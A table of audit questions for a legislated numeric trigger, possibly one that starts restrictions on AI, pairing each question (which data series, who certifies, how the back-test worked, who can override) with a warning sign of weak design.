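| Which number does the rule use? | Two people could choose different series or round differently |
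| Which version counts? | The text does not say what happens after a revision |
| Why is the threshold at this value? | The only reason is a perfect record on past data |
| What does each mistake cost? | Nobody has compared a false alarm with a miss |
| Would it fire today? | Nobody has calculated the result for the law's first day |
| How does the policy end? | It can stop while the problem continues, or a false alarm can last indefinitely |
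| What if the number is missing, wrong or measured in a new way? | Officials would have to decide at the time |
| Who measures and who certifies? | Someone who gains from the result can change the number or block the certificate |
| Who can override the result? | The power has no published reasons or no time limit |
| Can someone move the number without changing the problem? | No second measure would reveal it |
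| Does the number show the cause? | A restriction on AI could start because of something unrelated to AI |
| How did the back-test work? | It used today's figures, or left out false alarms, misses or delays |
| Has anyone else applied the text? | Two readers get different results from the same figures |
| Who can change the threshold? | A party close to it can choose the date |
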